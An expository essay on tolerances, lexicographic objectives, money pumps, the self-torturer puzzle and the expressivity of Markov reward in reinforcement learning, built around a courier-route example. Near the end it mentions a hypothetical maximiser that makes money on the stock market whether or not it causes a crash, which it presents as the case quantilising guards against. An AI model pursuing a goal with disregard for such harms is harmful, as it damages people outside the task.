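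They describe this as a guarantee that the needier patient will receive the organ, which is too strong for a noisy model. If the other patient would benefit far more, the needier patient's chance is only just over half at 65 days and about 87% at 200 days. It is also unclear whether anyone involved regards two months of need as negligible. Hüyük and colleagues explain that the American system first offers an organ according to how sick the patients are, and clinicians may then turn it down to wait for one that would help their patient more. This two-step process could produce a threshold in the data even if every doctor cared about each day.

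### Slack below the optimum

A planner that considers all the open routes together can avoid the cycle. It finds the highest return, keeps every route within a fixed slack of it, and then takes the quietest of those. With a slack of 0.15, the planner keeps A and B and takes B. It excludes C, which is only 0.1 worse than B but 0.2 worse than A. Because the slack is measured from the highest return, it is a tolerance ε rather than a threshold δ.

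The slack rule gives a clear answer for each set of open routes, but its answers for different sets can conflict. If the city closes A, the best return falls to 9.9, and the planner switches from B to C even though it wasn't using A. When only two routes are open, the slack rule is the same as the pairwise rule, so offering the routes two at a time still produces the cycle.

A fixed cut-off removes the conflict. If the designer gives no credit for returns above 9.85, A and B tie exactly at 9.85 while C stays at 9.8, and B remains the choice after A closes. No cycle can arise, because the planner compares both numbers exactly. The cap of 5 on the cell count in the cancer experiment works the same way. But the designer has to know roughly what return is achievable before setting the cut-off.

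*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) applies the slack rule to MDPs and lets the order of the objectives depend on the state. Its example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time first, perhaps with some slack so that it can include more of those roads. If the driver is tired, it puts self-driving roads first and allows no slack.

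Their algorithm solves the MDP for the first objective, removes every action in each state that falls too far below the best, and then solves for the second objective with the actions that remain. The slack on each action has to be much smaller than the slack on the whole plan, because the agent may use it at every step. For a total slack of ε, Wray and colleagues allow each action a shortfall of

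η = (1 − γ)ε

With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 0.15, the limit on each loss is only 0.0015. This is a worst-case limit, so it would forbid a single loss of 0.1 on route B even if the courier never lost anything again. Wray and colleagues note that a designer can relax it in practice.

They also show that a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights cannot always reproduce a lexicographic plan. The courier's routes are an example. Switching from A to B gives up 0.1 of return and spares 15 homes, and switching from B to C does the same. Any weight on noise that makes B better than A also makes C better than B, so no weight makes B the single best route.

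An agent that learns from experience also needs some tolerance because its estimates of two equally good actions will rarely match exactly. Without a tolerance, estimation errors on the first objective would decide nearly every such tie. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective, filters these in the same way on the second, and chooses at random from those that remain. They prove that it learns a policy that is optimal in the exact lexicographic sense if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. (Taken literally, this rules out exact ties, so the condition presumably covers only actions with unequal values.) In their theorem, τ absorbs estimation error and does not represent indifference to real differences.

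The designer usually can't know the smallest gap in advance. For larger values of τ, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), which matches the bound of Wray and colleagues. They also tested their algorithms with safety as the first objective. In a grid with unsafe squares, one version was the safest method tested but earned no reward.

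Tercan and Prabhu (2024) are more cautious about this line of work. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, they describe the few earlier algorithms for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them, and add that some fail to reach the goal. One difficulty is that whether a small loss in one state is acceptable may depend on the agent's losses in other states, which a rule that treats each state separately cannot take into account.

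A designer could also set a hard limit on one objective and maximise another, a formulation called a constrained MDP. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that turns a constrained MDP into a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues recommend the lexicographic form when the designer wants an agent to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be.

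### Is there a second objective at all?

A courier who takes route B over route A may not care about noise. A coarse reward function that gives both routes the same value, combined with an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, would explain the choice equally well. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the noise changes. If a new block of flats makes B the louder route, a courier whose second objective is to avoid noise will switch to A. A courier who breaks ties by tossing a coin will go on taking both routes, and one who takes the first route on the map will keep taking B.

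The noisy threshold model gives the size of the effect. The table uses the same values as before and shows how often the courier takes A instead of a second route with a lower return.

| Gap in return | Second route is quieter | Second route is louder | Coin toss, whatever the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 97% | 80% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few dozen choices between A and B at each noise level would be enough to distinguish rates of 38% and 92% from a steady 65%. The observer should change only the noise. In ordinary deliveries, a quieter street may also be shadier or have fewer traffic lights, so the observer couldn't tell from the records which difference affected the choice.

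A courier who simply trades noise against return would also respond to noise. Larger gaps help to distinguish this courier from the lexicographic one. If the courier trades at a fixed rate, enough extra noise on route A will make D the better choice. Under the lexicographic account, noise matters only when the returns tie, so no amount of it will move the courier from A to D. The transplant data are weak evidence on this point because Hüyük and colleagues could observe only the differences in need and benefit that happened to occur.

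New routes provide another test. Suppose a route E opens with a return of 9.95 and disturbs 5 homes. A courier with a second objective should take E over both A and B from the first day. If the courier instead has a coarse reward and an arbitrary rule, the observer can't predict the choice without specifying the rule, and if the rule is "take the quieter one", the two accounts are the same.

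## How small losses add up over many choices

A courier who takes route B instead of route A every day for a year gives up 0.1 each time, or 36.5 in total. This is 1% of the 3,650 that route A would have earned, and the proportion is the same as on a single day because the courier compares the returns of single deliveries. Many agents instead compare actions by their long-run value, which includes everything they expect to earn afterwards. If such an agent ignores a gap at every step because it is tiny relative to that value, it can lose a large proportion of what it could have earned.

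### From one choice to the whole course

Suppose that in every state the agent's policy π picks an action worth at most ε less than the best one, according to the optimal values Q\*. Then its total loss from a starting state s₀ has a limit:

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

Wray and colleagues apply this bound in reverse when they shrink the slack on each action to (1 − γ)ε. The bound follows from the performance-difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first references for the lemma. The argument has five steps.

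1. Let ℓₜ = V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) be the loss at step t. This is what the agent would lose by taking aₜ once and then acting optimally for ever.
2. By the Bellman equation, ℓₜ = V\*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV\*(sₜ₊₁) on average.
3. Multiply each ℓₜ by γᵗ and add them up. Step 0 contributes −γV\*(s₁) and step 1 contributes +γV\*(s₁), so these cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only V\*(s₀), the discounted rewards and one last term remain, and the last term shrinks to zero if rewards are bounded.
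4. The expected total of the discounted rewards is V^π(s₀), so V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …].
5. If no loss exceeds ε, the right-hand side is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals ε/(1 − γ).

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to compare any two policies. The equation in step 4 is exact, and it is often more useful than the bound because it counts only the losses in states the agent visits. An agent that meets only one near-tie loses at most ε. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a version for a fixed number of steps, in which the total is a sum, so the loss over H steps is at most Hε. It also notes that the equation holds when there are several optimal policies. An exact tie adds nothing to the total, however the agent breaks it.

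An exact maximiser can lose value in the same way if its estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose it estimates the optimal value of every state to within ε and always takes the action that looks best. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that its loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate its chosen action by γε and underrate the best one by γε, so it can lose up to 2γε on a single choice. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose estimates are off by 0.1 could lose as much as 19.8.

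### A gap of 0.1% that costs 10%

An example with one state reaches the bound. At every step the agent chooses between an action that gives a reward of 1.0 and one that gives 0.9, and γ is 0.99. Always taking the first action is optimal and is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Taking the second action once and the first from then on is worth 0.9 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.9, so each such choice loses 0.1, or 0.1% of the optimal value. But always taking the second action is worth only 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. The loss is then 10, which equals the bound of 0.1/(1 − 0.99).

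The value of 99.9 assumes that the agent will behave optimally from the next step onwards, which this agent never does. Correcting the assumption doesn't make the problem any easier to see. If the agent knows it will always take the second action in future, that action is worth 90 to it now, and the first is worth 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1. The gap is still 0.1. Each choice really does cost only 0.1, whatever the agent does at the others, and the loss of 10 belongs to the whole series. (An agent that tosses a coin at every step loses 5.)

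A percentage tolerance on long-run values is especially risky. Tercan and Prabhu describe a relative slack, which accepts any action worth more than (1 − η) times the best one. Suppose the best action is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.99. An action that gives no reward now is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 if the agent acts optimally afterwards, only 1% below the best. A slack of slightly more than 1% would let the agent take that action at every step and never receive any reward.

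The apparent size of the loss also depends on how the designer reports it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures a policy's shortfall as a discounted average per time step, because total values often grow without limit as γ approaches 1. By this measure, the agent that earns 90 falls short by 0.1. A designer who asks for a policy within 0.1 of optimal could mean either measure, and the two differ here by a factor of 100.

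### The self-torturer

In these examples, someone who knows the task reward can say how much each choice loses. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a case in which it is hard to find a loss at any step. A person wears a device that delivers an electric current, controlled by a dial with a thousand tiny steps. In the version in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the dial up one step, and can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every step seems to bring her money without making her feel worse. At the highest setting she is in unbearable pain, and would gladly return all the money and pay extra to be back at the start.

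Her preferences form a cycle like the ones Tversky looked for, and when two levels of pain feel the same, she chooses the one that comes with more money. The case is puzzling because these preferences seem ordinary. Most people would accept a large sum for an increase in pain they couldn't feel, but would refuse any sum for lasting agony.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that the steps are not all negligible. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. Since the top and bottom settings feel different, she must use some descriptions at least slightly more often for one setting than for its neighbour. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that she should treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more. At some point on the dial,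 the expected extra pain will outweigh the money.

Simple arithmetic supports them if the pains and the payments both add up. If a thousand steps do more harm in total than a thousand payments do good, at least one step must do more harm than its payment does good. In an MDP the losses always add up, as the equation in step 4 shows, so a designer with a task reward should accept this reply. It is less clear that pain adds up. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, and what she would say on other occasions doesn't show that two settings feel different now.

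They also object that the reply has implausible consequences for single choices. Barry has chronic back pain that is as bad as the self-torturer's at one of the middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Taking the money seems reasonable, but if the self-torturer ought to refuse the next step at that setting, standard theory implies that Barry ought to refuse the injection too. Smoking raises a similar difficulty. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure, then every choice to smoke is the same. Standard theory then allows a person with stable preferences to smoke always or never, but not to smoke a few cigarettes and stop. This verdict is less severe than it sounds, because by the theory's own measure someone who smokes a few cigarettes and stops loses only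 a little.

Another response is to fix a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan still binds an agent who foresaw everything relevant when making it. Michael Bratman argues that a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 25 should do so, because if she abandons that plan she can expect to continue to the top setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman question this expectation. If setting 26 is also acceptable, she could stop there with another $100,000, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that she pick a stopping point at random from a range she considers safe.

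That objection counts against the claim that leaving the plan is always irrational, but it doesn't show that the plan is useless, especially for someone who knows they tend to go past their stopping point. A designer can also build a machine that keeps to its stopping point, and then it matters little whether that point is 25 or 26. MacIntosh rejects a different part of the puzzle in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), arguing that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose by them. But this doesn't help a self-torturer who wants to avoid the top of the dial.

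Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is to accept that some aims are vague. Someone writing a book could always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but they will never finish if they reason this way every time. The aim requires only that they write often enough, so no single hour of writing is necessary. It also permits them to write at a given moment even when they would rather do something else. The self-torturer has two such aims, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain, and she is rational if she stops at a point that satisfies both. On this view, a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

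This fits both Barry and the self-torturer, since Barry faces one choice and she faces a thousand. However, Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the case for it fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. The sorites is the paradox in which taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, until none is left. If vague projects are only instances of that paradox, they give no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman also concede that there may be no procedure for deciding what an agent with vague aims should do in every situation. Their view suggests that someone programming a courier could use any number in an acceptable range, but the programmer would still have to choose one.

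### Trading with an indifferent courier

Someone else can also lead an agent through a chain of near-ties for profit. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends using such cases to show that certain preferences are irrational. These arguments usually target cycles of strict preferences, like the courier's when noise breaks its ties. A courier with a threshold of 0.15 and no second objective has no such cycle, and Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument doesn't cover other kinds of intransitivity.

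A trader could still try the following:

1. Offer B in exchange for A, free of charge. The two tie, so the courier may accept.
2. Offer C in exchange for B. These also tie.
3. Offer A in exchange for C and a fee of 0.04. A less the fee is worth 9.96, which is 0.16 more than C, so the courier pays.

The courier is back on A and 0.04 poorer, so twenty-five rounds would cost it 1.0. The fee has to stay below 0.05, or the courier will no longer prefer A to C.

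This works only if the courier agrees to the first two swaps, although it gains nothing from them. If it trades only for something it prefers, every trade raises its value by more than 0.15, so no series of trades can leave it worse off. To get this courier to accept the first swap, the trader would have to add a bonus of more than 0.25 to B, far more than the trader could win back. A courier that tosses a coin over tied offers is not safe, because the trader can repeat each offer until the courier accepts.

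Gustafsson tries to turn the ties into strict preferences. He assumes that if two options are equally good and one gets slightly worse, the agent should prefer the other, and a cycle of strict preferences follows. The threshold courier doesn't satisfy this assumption, because taking 0.04 from B leaves it tied with A. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference is as insensitive to small losses as incomparability is, and so is open to a version of the pump he uses against incomparable options. This insensitivity is a weakness, because a courier that applies its threshold to payments treats A and A less 0.1 as tied. It might therefore hand over 0.1 whenever a trader asks, even if the trader doesn't offer a different route.

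Gustafsson's other argument uses gambles. Let one of three equally likely events decide which route the courier gets.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | C | B | A |
| Third | B | A | C |

The first gamble is noticeably better than the second in event 1 and ties with it in the other two. If an agent should prefer a gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the rest, it should prefer the first to the second. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, which is a cycle. But each gamble has an expected return of 9.9, so a courier that compares expected returns treats all three as tied. The courier has good reason to reject the principle here, because the first gamble actually returns 0.1 less than the second in each of the two events counted as ties, and these losses cancel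 its gain of 0.2 in event 1.

The courier must also be short-sighted for its losses to add up this way. A common response to money pumps is that an agent who sees the exploitation coming will refuse to trade. Dougherty tries to overcome this response with a modified pump in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. Foresight protects a threshold agent only if it reaches far enough. A courier who foresees one round compares A with A minus 0.04 and treats them as equal. It has to foresee four rounds, a total loss of 0.16, before it notices the difference.

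### Three rules for the courier

Suppose the city fills the gap between C and D with new routes worth 9.7, 9.6 and so on down to 7.1. Every morning a dispatcher offers to move the courier to the next route down, and the courier accepts whenever its rule allows. All the routes stay open. The first two rules in the table use a margin of 0.15, and the third limits total losses over the year to 2.0.

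| Rule | Effect of the daily offers | Loss over the year | What the courier must know or remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the current route | Reaches D after 30 days | 1,051.5 | The current route and the offer |
| Compare with the best open route | Moves to B and stays there | 36.5 | The best open route's return |
| Limit the total loss | Takes worse routes until the limit, then A | At most 2.0 | The best open route's return and all losses so far |

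If the courier compares each offer with its current route, it can drift all the way to the last route, because no offer is more than 0.1 worse than the route before it. If it compares each offer with the best open route instead, the drift stops at B. The courier still loses 0.1 every day, and its total discounted loss can be at most ε/(1 − γ).

The second rule also depends on the best route staying open. If each route closes for good when the courier leaves it, as each setting does for the self-torturer, then the best open route gets worse with every move, and the courier still drifts to D. It could prevent this by remembering what A was worth, or by looking ahead and comparing long-run values. Leaving A permanently lowers its reward by 0.1 every day from then on, which adds up to 10 with γ = 0.99 per day. This is far more than 0.15, so the courier would refuse the first offer.

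A limit on the total loss prevents both problems, but the courier has to track the losses so far. In an MDP, this requires adding the remaining allowance to the state, so the courier may have to act differently on the same street on different days. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate the importance of memory with an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each step and has no reason to expect another. He seems rational at every step even if he ends in agony. A courier with no memory could safely lose only an equal share of the limit each day, about 0.0055, which would rule out B altogether.

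The designer could avoid keeping an account of losses by deciding in advance which actions to allow. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) studies policies that give a set of allowed actions in each state, chosen so that even the worst combination stays within ε of the optimal return. There may be several ways to choose these sets. For example, if the courier makes two deliveries a day and may lose 0.15 in total, the designer can allow B in the morning or in the evening, but not both.

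With discounting, it also matters when the designer measures the loss. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, a policy that is within ε of optimal at the start may not be later on. In the example with rewards of 1.0 per step, an agent with a total allowance of 1 could act perfectly for 459 steps and earn nothing afterwards, because the lost rewards, discounted to the start, are worth only about 0.99. Requiring the policy to stay within the allowance from every state rules this out if the agent keeps to one policy. If the courier makes a new plan each morning with a fresh allowance, it can plan to take B today and A on every later day, then make the same plan again tomorrow.

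## Specifying a range of acceptable behaviour with a reward function

A designer who lets the courier take route B once a day, in the morning or the evening, has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives only a reward function, so the designer has to find rewards that separate the acceptable behaviour from the rest, and for some ranges no such rewards exist.

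In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice chooses a task and writes a reward function to convey it to Bob, who maximises the reward. Her task may specify which policies are acceptable and which are not. (Abel and colleagues also study tasks that rank policies or trajectories.) They consider only deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, and they judge each policy by its value from the starting state. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

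A reward function can express such a task in two ways:

- Exact realisation: every acceptable policy has the optimal value, and every unacceptable policy has a lower value.
- Range realisation: every acceptable policy is within some tolerance ε of the optimal value and has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

Exact realisation is the special case in which ε is zero. Range realisation lets the acceptable policies differ in value, which some tasks require.

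### Three acceptable policies out of four

Suppose the courier's deliveries alternate between morning and evening, starting with a morning, and γ is 0.9 per delivery. Let AB be the policy of taking A every morning and B every evening, and name the other three policies the same way. The designer accepts AA, AB and BA but not BB. Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure to show that range realisation can succeed where exact realisation fails.

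The choice of route doesn't affect which delivery comes next. Switching from A to B in the morning therefore changes the value by the same amount whatever the courier does in the evening, and so

V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA) − V(AA)

Exact realisation requires AA, AB and BA to have the same value, v. Then V(BB) = v + v − v = v, and BB is optimal too. (In their proof, Abel and colleagues write that equal values for AB and BA are enough to give BB the same value. AA has to match them as well, but exact realisation requires that anyway, so the result stands.)

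A small difference in reward between the routes solves the problem. If A gives a reward of 10.0 and B gives 9.9, every use of B lowers the value, so BB falls below the other three policies.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value if both routes earn 10.0 | Value if B earns 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| AB | Yes | 100 | 99.53 |
| BA | Yes | 100 | 99.47 |
| BB | No | 100 | 99.00 |

Any tolerance of at least about 0.53 and less than 1.0 now admits exactly the three acceptable policies. The designer may have added the 0.1 only to push BB below the rest, and it doesn't have to measure anything about the routes.

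The designer can't make the acceptable policies nearly equal while keeping BB far below them. BB's shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls of AB and BA, so it is at most twice the larger of the two. Longer sequences leave even less room for the tolerance. If a week has fourteen deliveries and the only unacceptable policy takes B on all of them, some acceptable policy must lose at least 13/14 as much as the unacceptable one, and the tolerance has to fall between those two losses.

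### Tasks that no reward expresses

Now suppose the designer wants each route used exactly once a day, so that only AB and BA are acceptable. Rearranging the equation gives

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

If AB and BA were each better than both AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express this task, even with a range. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't help.

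The general obstacle is that any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If the starting policy is acceptable, every policy along the way must be acceptable too, since each is at least as good as the first. The acceptable policies must therefore form a connected set, in which single-state changes can lead from any member to any other without leaving the set. AB and BA do not form a connected set, because they differ in both states and the policies between them, AA and BB, are unacceptable.

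The same obstacle prevents a reward function from expressing the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The task has four acceptable policies, one each for north, south, east and west, and any two of them choose different actions in every cell. A designer could easily want something like this, for example so that people can predict where a robot will go.

Another, less important kind of inexpressible task requires accepting one policy and rejecting another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies have the same value from the start, so no reward can make one acceptable and the other not.

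For exact realisation, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires that the designer be able to list the allowed actions in each state and accept every policy that uses only those actions. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes the accepted policies optimal. The rule against taking B twice does not meet this condition, because whether B is allowed in the evening depends on what the courier does in the morning.

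### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a set of acceptable policies or reports that there is none. It uses each policy's discounted visitation, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits scaled down by the discount factor. A policy's value is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The rewards are the unknowns, so the conditions on them are linear.

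1. Compute the discounted visitation of every acceptable policy.
2. List the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute their visitations. Abel and colleagues call these policies the fringe.
3. Require every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by at least some margin. For exact realisation, also require the acceptable policies to have equal values.
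4. Use linear programming to find the rewards with the largest margin, keeping the rewards within fixed bounds. If the margin is positive, these rewards express the task. If it is zero, no rewards do.

We need no separate conditions for the other unacceptable policies. If we improve any of them one state at a time, we eventually reach an acceptable policy, and the last policy before it is on the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than every acceptable policy. In the courier's original task, the fringe contains only BB.

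The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its input includes the whole list of acceptable policies. An environment with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies, so a designer whose task allows many of them might have to supply a very long list. Abel and colleagues also prove that a related problem, finding rewards that rank policies in a given way, becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only finitely many values, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

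A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same two states and two actions. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. An agent that does this ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so a reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment but not in both. The algorithm can look for a single reward that works in several environments, but the designer has to know which environments to include.

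To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. Range realisation succeeded clearly more often than exact realisation, and success became rarer as the sets grew or their policies became less alike.

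Randomly drawn policies are a poor guide to what designers want, and Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on their choice of environments. A real designer's acceptable policies are probably more alike than random ones, which would make them easier to express. But using each route once a day is an ordinary rule, and no Markov reward can express it with the given states.

In a second experiment, a learning agent crossed a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall. It slipped sideways on 35% of moves. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that they steered away from the fire and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from a reward function that the algorithm had designed. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy stayed slightly different from both. Abel and colleagues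 don't regard either result as better, because the two reward functions describe different tasks.

### A reward with a cut-off

The designer could also give the courier a reward function and a number c, and accept any policy with a value of at least c. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that some reward function and c separate a given list of good policies from a list of bad ones if and only if the convex hulls of the two lists' visitations do not overlap. The convex hull of a set of points contains all their weighted averages, so the convex hull of three corners of a rectangle is a filled triangle.

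Each policy's visitation is a point, and the policy's value is a weighted sum of that point's coordinates. A reward with a cut-off therefore separates the good policies from the bad ones with a flat boundary, which is possible exactly when the hulls of their two sets of points are disjoint.

Two coordinates are enough to describe each of the courier's policies, the discounted numbers of B deliveries in the morning and in the evening. AA is at (0, 0), BA at (5.26, 0), AB at (0, 4.74) and BB at (5.26, 4.74). These are the corners of a rectangle, and a straight line can separate BB from the other three. If the task is to use each route once a day, the good policies, AB and BA, are at the ends of one diagonal, and the bad ones, AA and BB, are at the ends of the other. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can separate the good policies from the bad ones.

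Several rewards, each with its own cut-off, can express more tasks than one can. Miura proves that they can express any task in which no bad policy lies in the convex hull of the good ones. This condition holds for deterministic policies unless a good and a bad policy have identical visitations. For the task of using each route once a day, two rewards are enough. The first gives 1 for every B delivery and has a cut-off of 2. AA has a value of 0 and fails. The second gives −1 for every B delivery and has a cut-off of −8. BB has a value of −10 and fails. AB and BA pass both cut-offs.

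Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can give one value to all policies that reach the cut-off and a lower value to all the others, if some policies reach it and others don't. Their result covers random policies as well as deterministic ones. If the courier gradually raises its probability of taking A, its expected return changes continuously under any Markov reward, but a ranking with only two levels would require a jump.

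An agent may still be able to pursue a goal that no reward function can express. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) prove in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that an optimal policy exists whenever preferences are complete, transitive and "consistent". Consistency is a weaker form of the independence condition under which mixing in a third option may turn a strict preference into a tie, but can't reverse a preference or break a tie. One of their examples of such a goal treats a particular event as an unacceptable risk.

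A preference for merely reaching a cut-off is not consistent in this sense. With a cut-off of 99.2, policies worth 100 and 99.3 are equally good. But if each is mixed at even odds with a policy worth 99.0, the averages are 99.5 and 99.15, and only the first reaches the cut-off. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cut-offs, but a designer hardly needs it, because the policy with the highest value reaches the cut-off whenever any policy does.

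### The tolerance is separate from the reward

The courier's rewards of 10.0 and 9.9 can express several tasks. With no tolerance, only AA is acceptable. A tolerance of 0.5 also allows AB, 0.6 adds BA, and 1.0 allows everything. The tolerance is therefore part of the specification, and an agent given only the rewards cannot tell which task the designer meant.

An ordinary maximiser given these rewards will settle on AA. This is fine if any acceptable policy will do, since AA is acceptable. But if the designer added the 0.1 only to exclude BB, the courier will never use B, even though the designer didn't mean to discourage using it once a day. The maximiser will also act on any small errors in the rewards.

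### Accepting anything above the cut-off

One remedy is to give the agent the cut-off and let it stop once it finds a policy that passes. The economist Herbert Simon developed this idea for human choice and called it satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his circumstances well and can calculate which action takes him highest on his scale of preferences. He proposed instead an agent with an aspiration level, who stops searching at the first option that meets it. In one version, the aspiration level rises after success and falls after failure, so the agent doesn't have to know in advance what it can achieve.

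With a cut-off of 99.2, a satisficing courier may settle on AA, AB or BA, depending on the order in which it searches. The search order is therefore a tie-breaking rule, though the designer may not have thought of it as one. A program that considers policies in alphabetical order will stop at AA and behave just like a maximiser. One that starts from BB and changes the morning route first will stop at AB.

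A cut-off permits moderate behaviour without requiring it. If the agent searches with a powerful optimiser, it may well find the highest-value policy first, which passes. The cut-off also applies to the expected total, not to each day. A courier that tosses a coin before every delivery has a value of 99.5 and passes, even though it takes B twice on a quarter of all days.

### Flattening the reward

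The designer could instead give every acceptable policy the same reward, so that a maximiser has no reason to prefer one to another. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest does this, but only if the designer can say which actions are allowed in each state.

For the rule against taking B twice, the designer can meet this condition by having the evening state record which route the courier took that morning. The designer can then give −1 for taking B in the evening after taking it in the morning, and 0 for everything else. Every way of following the rule is then exactly optimal, and breaking it is not. The same method works for the rule of using each route once a day, which requires the evening's route to differ from the morning's.

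This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which hold the states fixed. Abel and colleagues fixed them partly because learning becomes much harder as the history that matters gets longer. Remembering one delivery is easy, but a rule such as "take B at most a hundred times a year" needs a counter, and the number of states grows with the size of the counter.

After flattening, the tie-breaking rule alone determines which acceptable policy the agent follows. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds, or one that adds a tiny bonus for speed, may take A on every delivery. Flattening also discards information. If the 0.1 stood for fuel, the courier no longer has any reason to save fuel, even when saving it has no other drawback.

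### Choosing at random from the better policies

If the designer wants variety, the agent can choose at random, but a Markov reward can't make it do so. Skalse and Abate point out that no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A mixture of actions is optimal only if each action in it is also optimal, so the randomness has to come from the agent's rule for choosing actions.

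Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind called quantilising. Her abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a fraction q and a base distribution over options, such as the behaviour of people who do the job safely. It ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks an option at random from what remains.

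Suppose human couriers follow AA on 10% of days, AB on 30%, BA on 40% and BB on 20%. With q = 0.5, a quantiliser keeps the best half of this distribution, which contains all the days with AA and AB and a quarter of those with BA, so it chooses AA 20% of the time, AB 60% and BA 20%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantiliser so that options tied at the edge of the top fraction share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. If AA, AB and BA tied, the quantiliser would therefore choose them in the human proportions of 1 to 3 to 4.

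Quantilising makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If human couriers cause an average harm of c that the reward doesn't measure, a quantiliser causes at most c/q on average. A maximiser has no such limit, since it may always choose an option that people almost never take. Among all rules with this 1/q limit on probabilities, quantilising has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best options as much probability as the limit allows.

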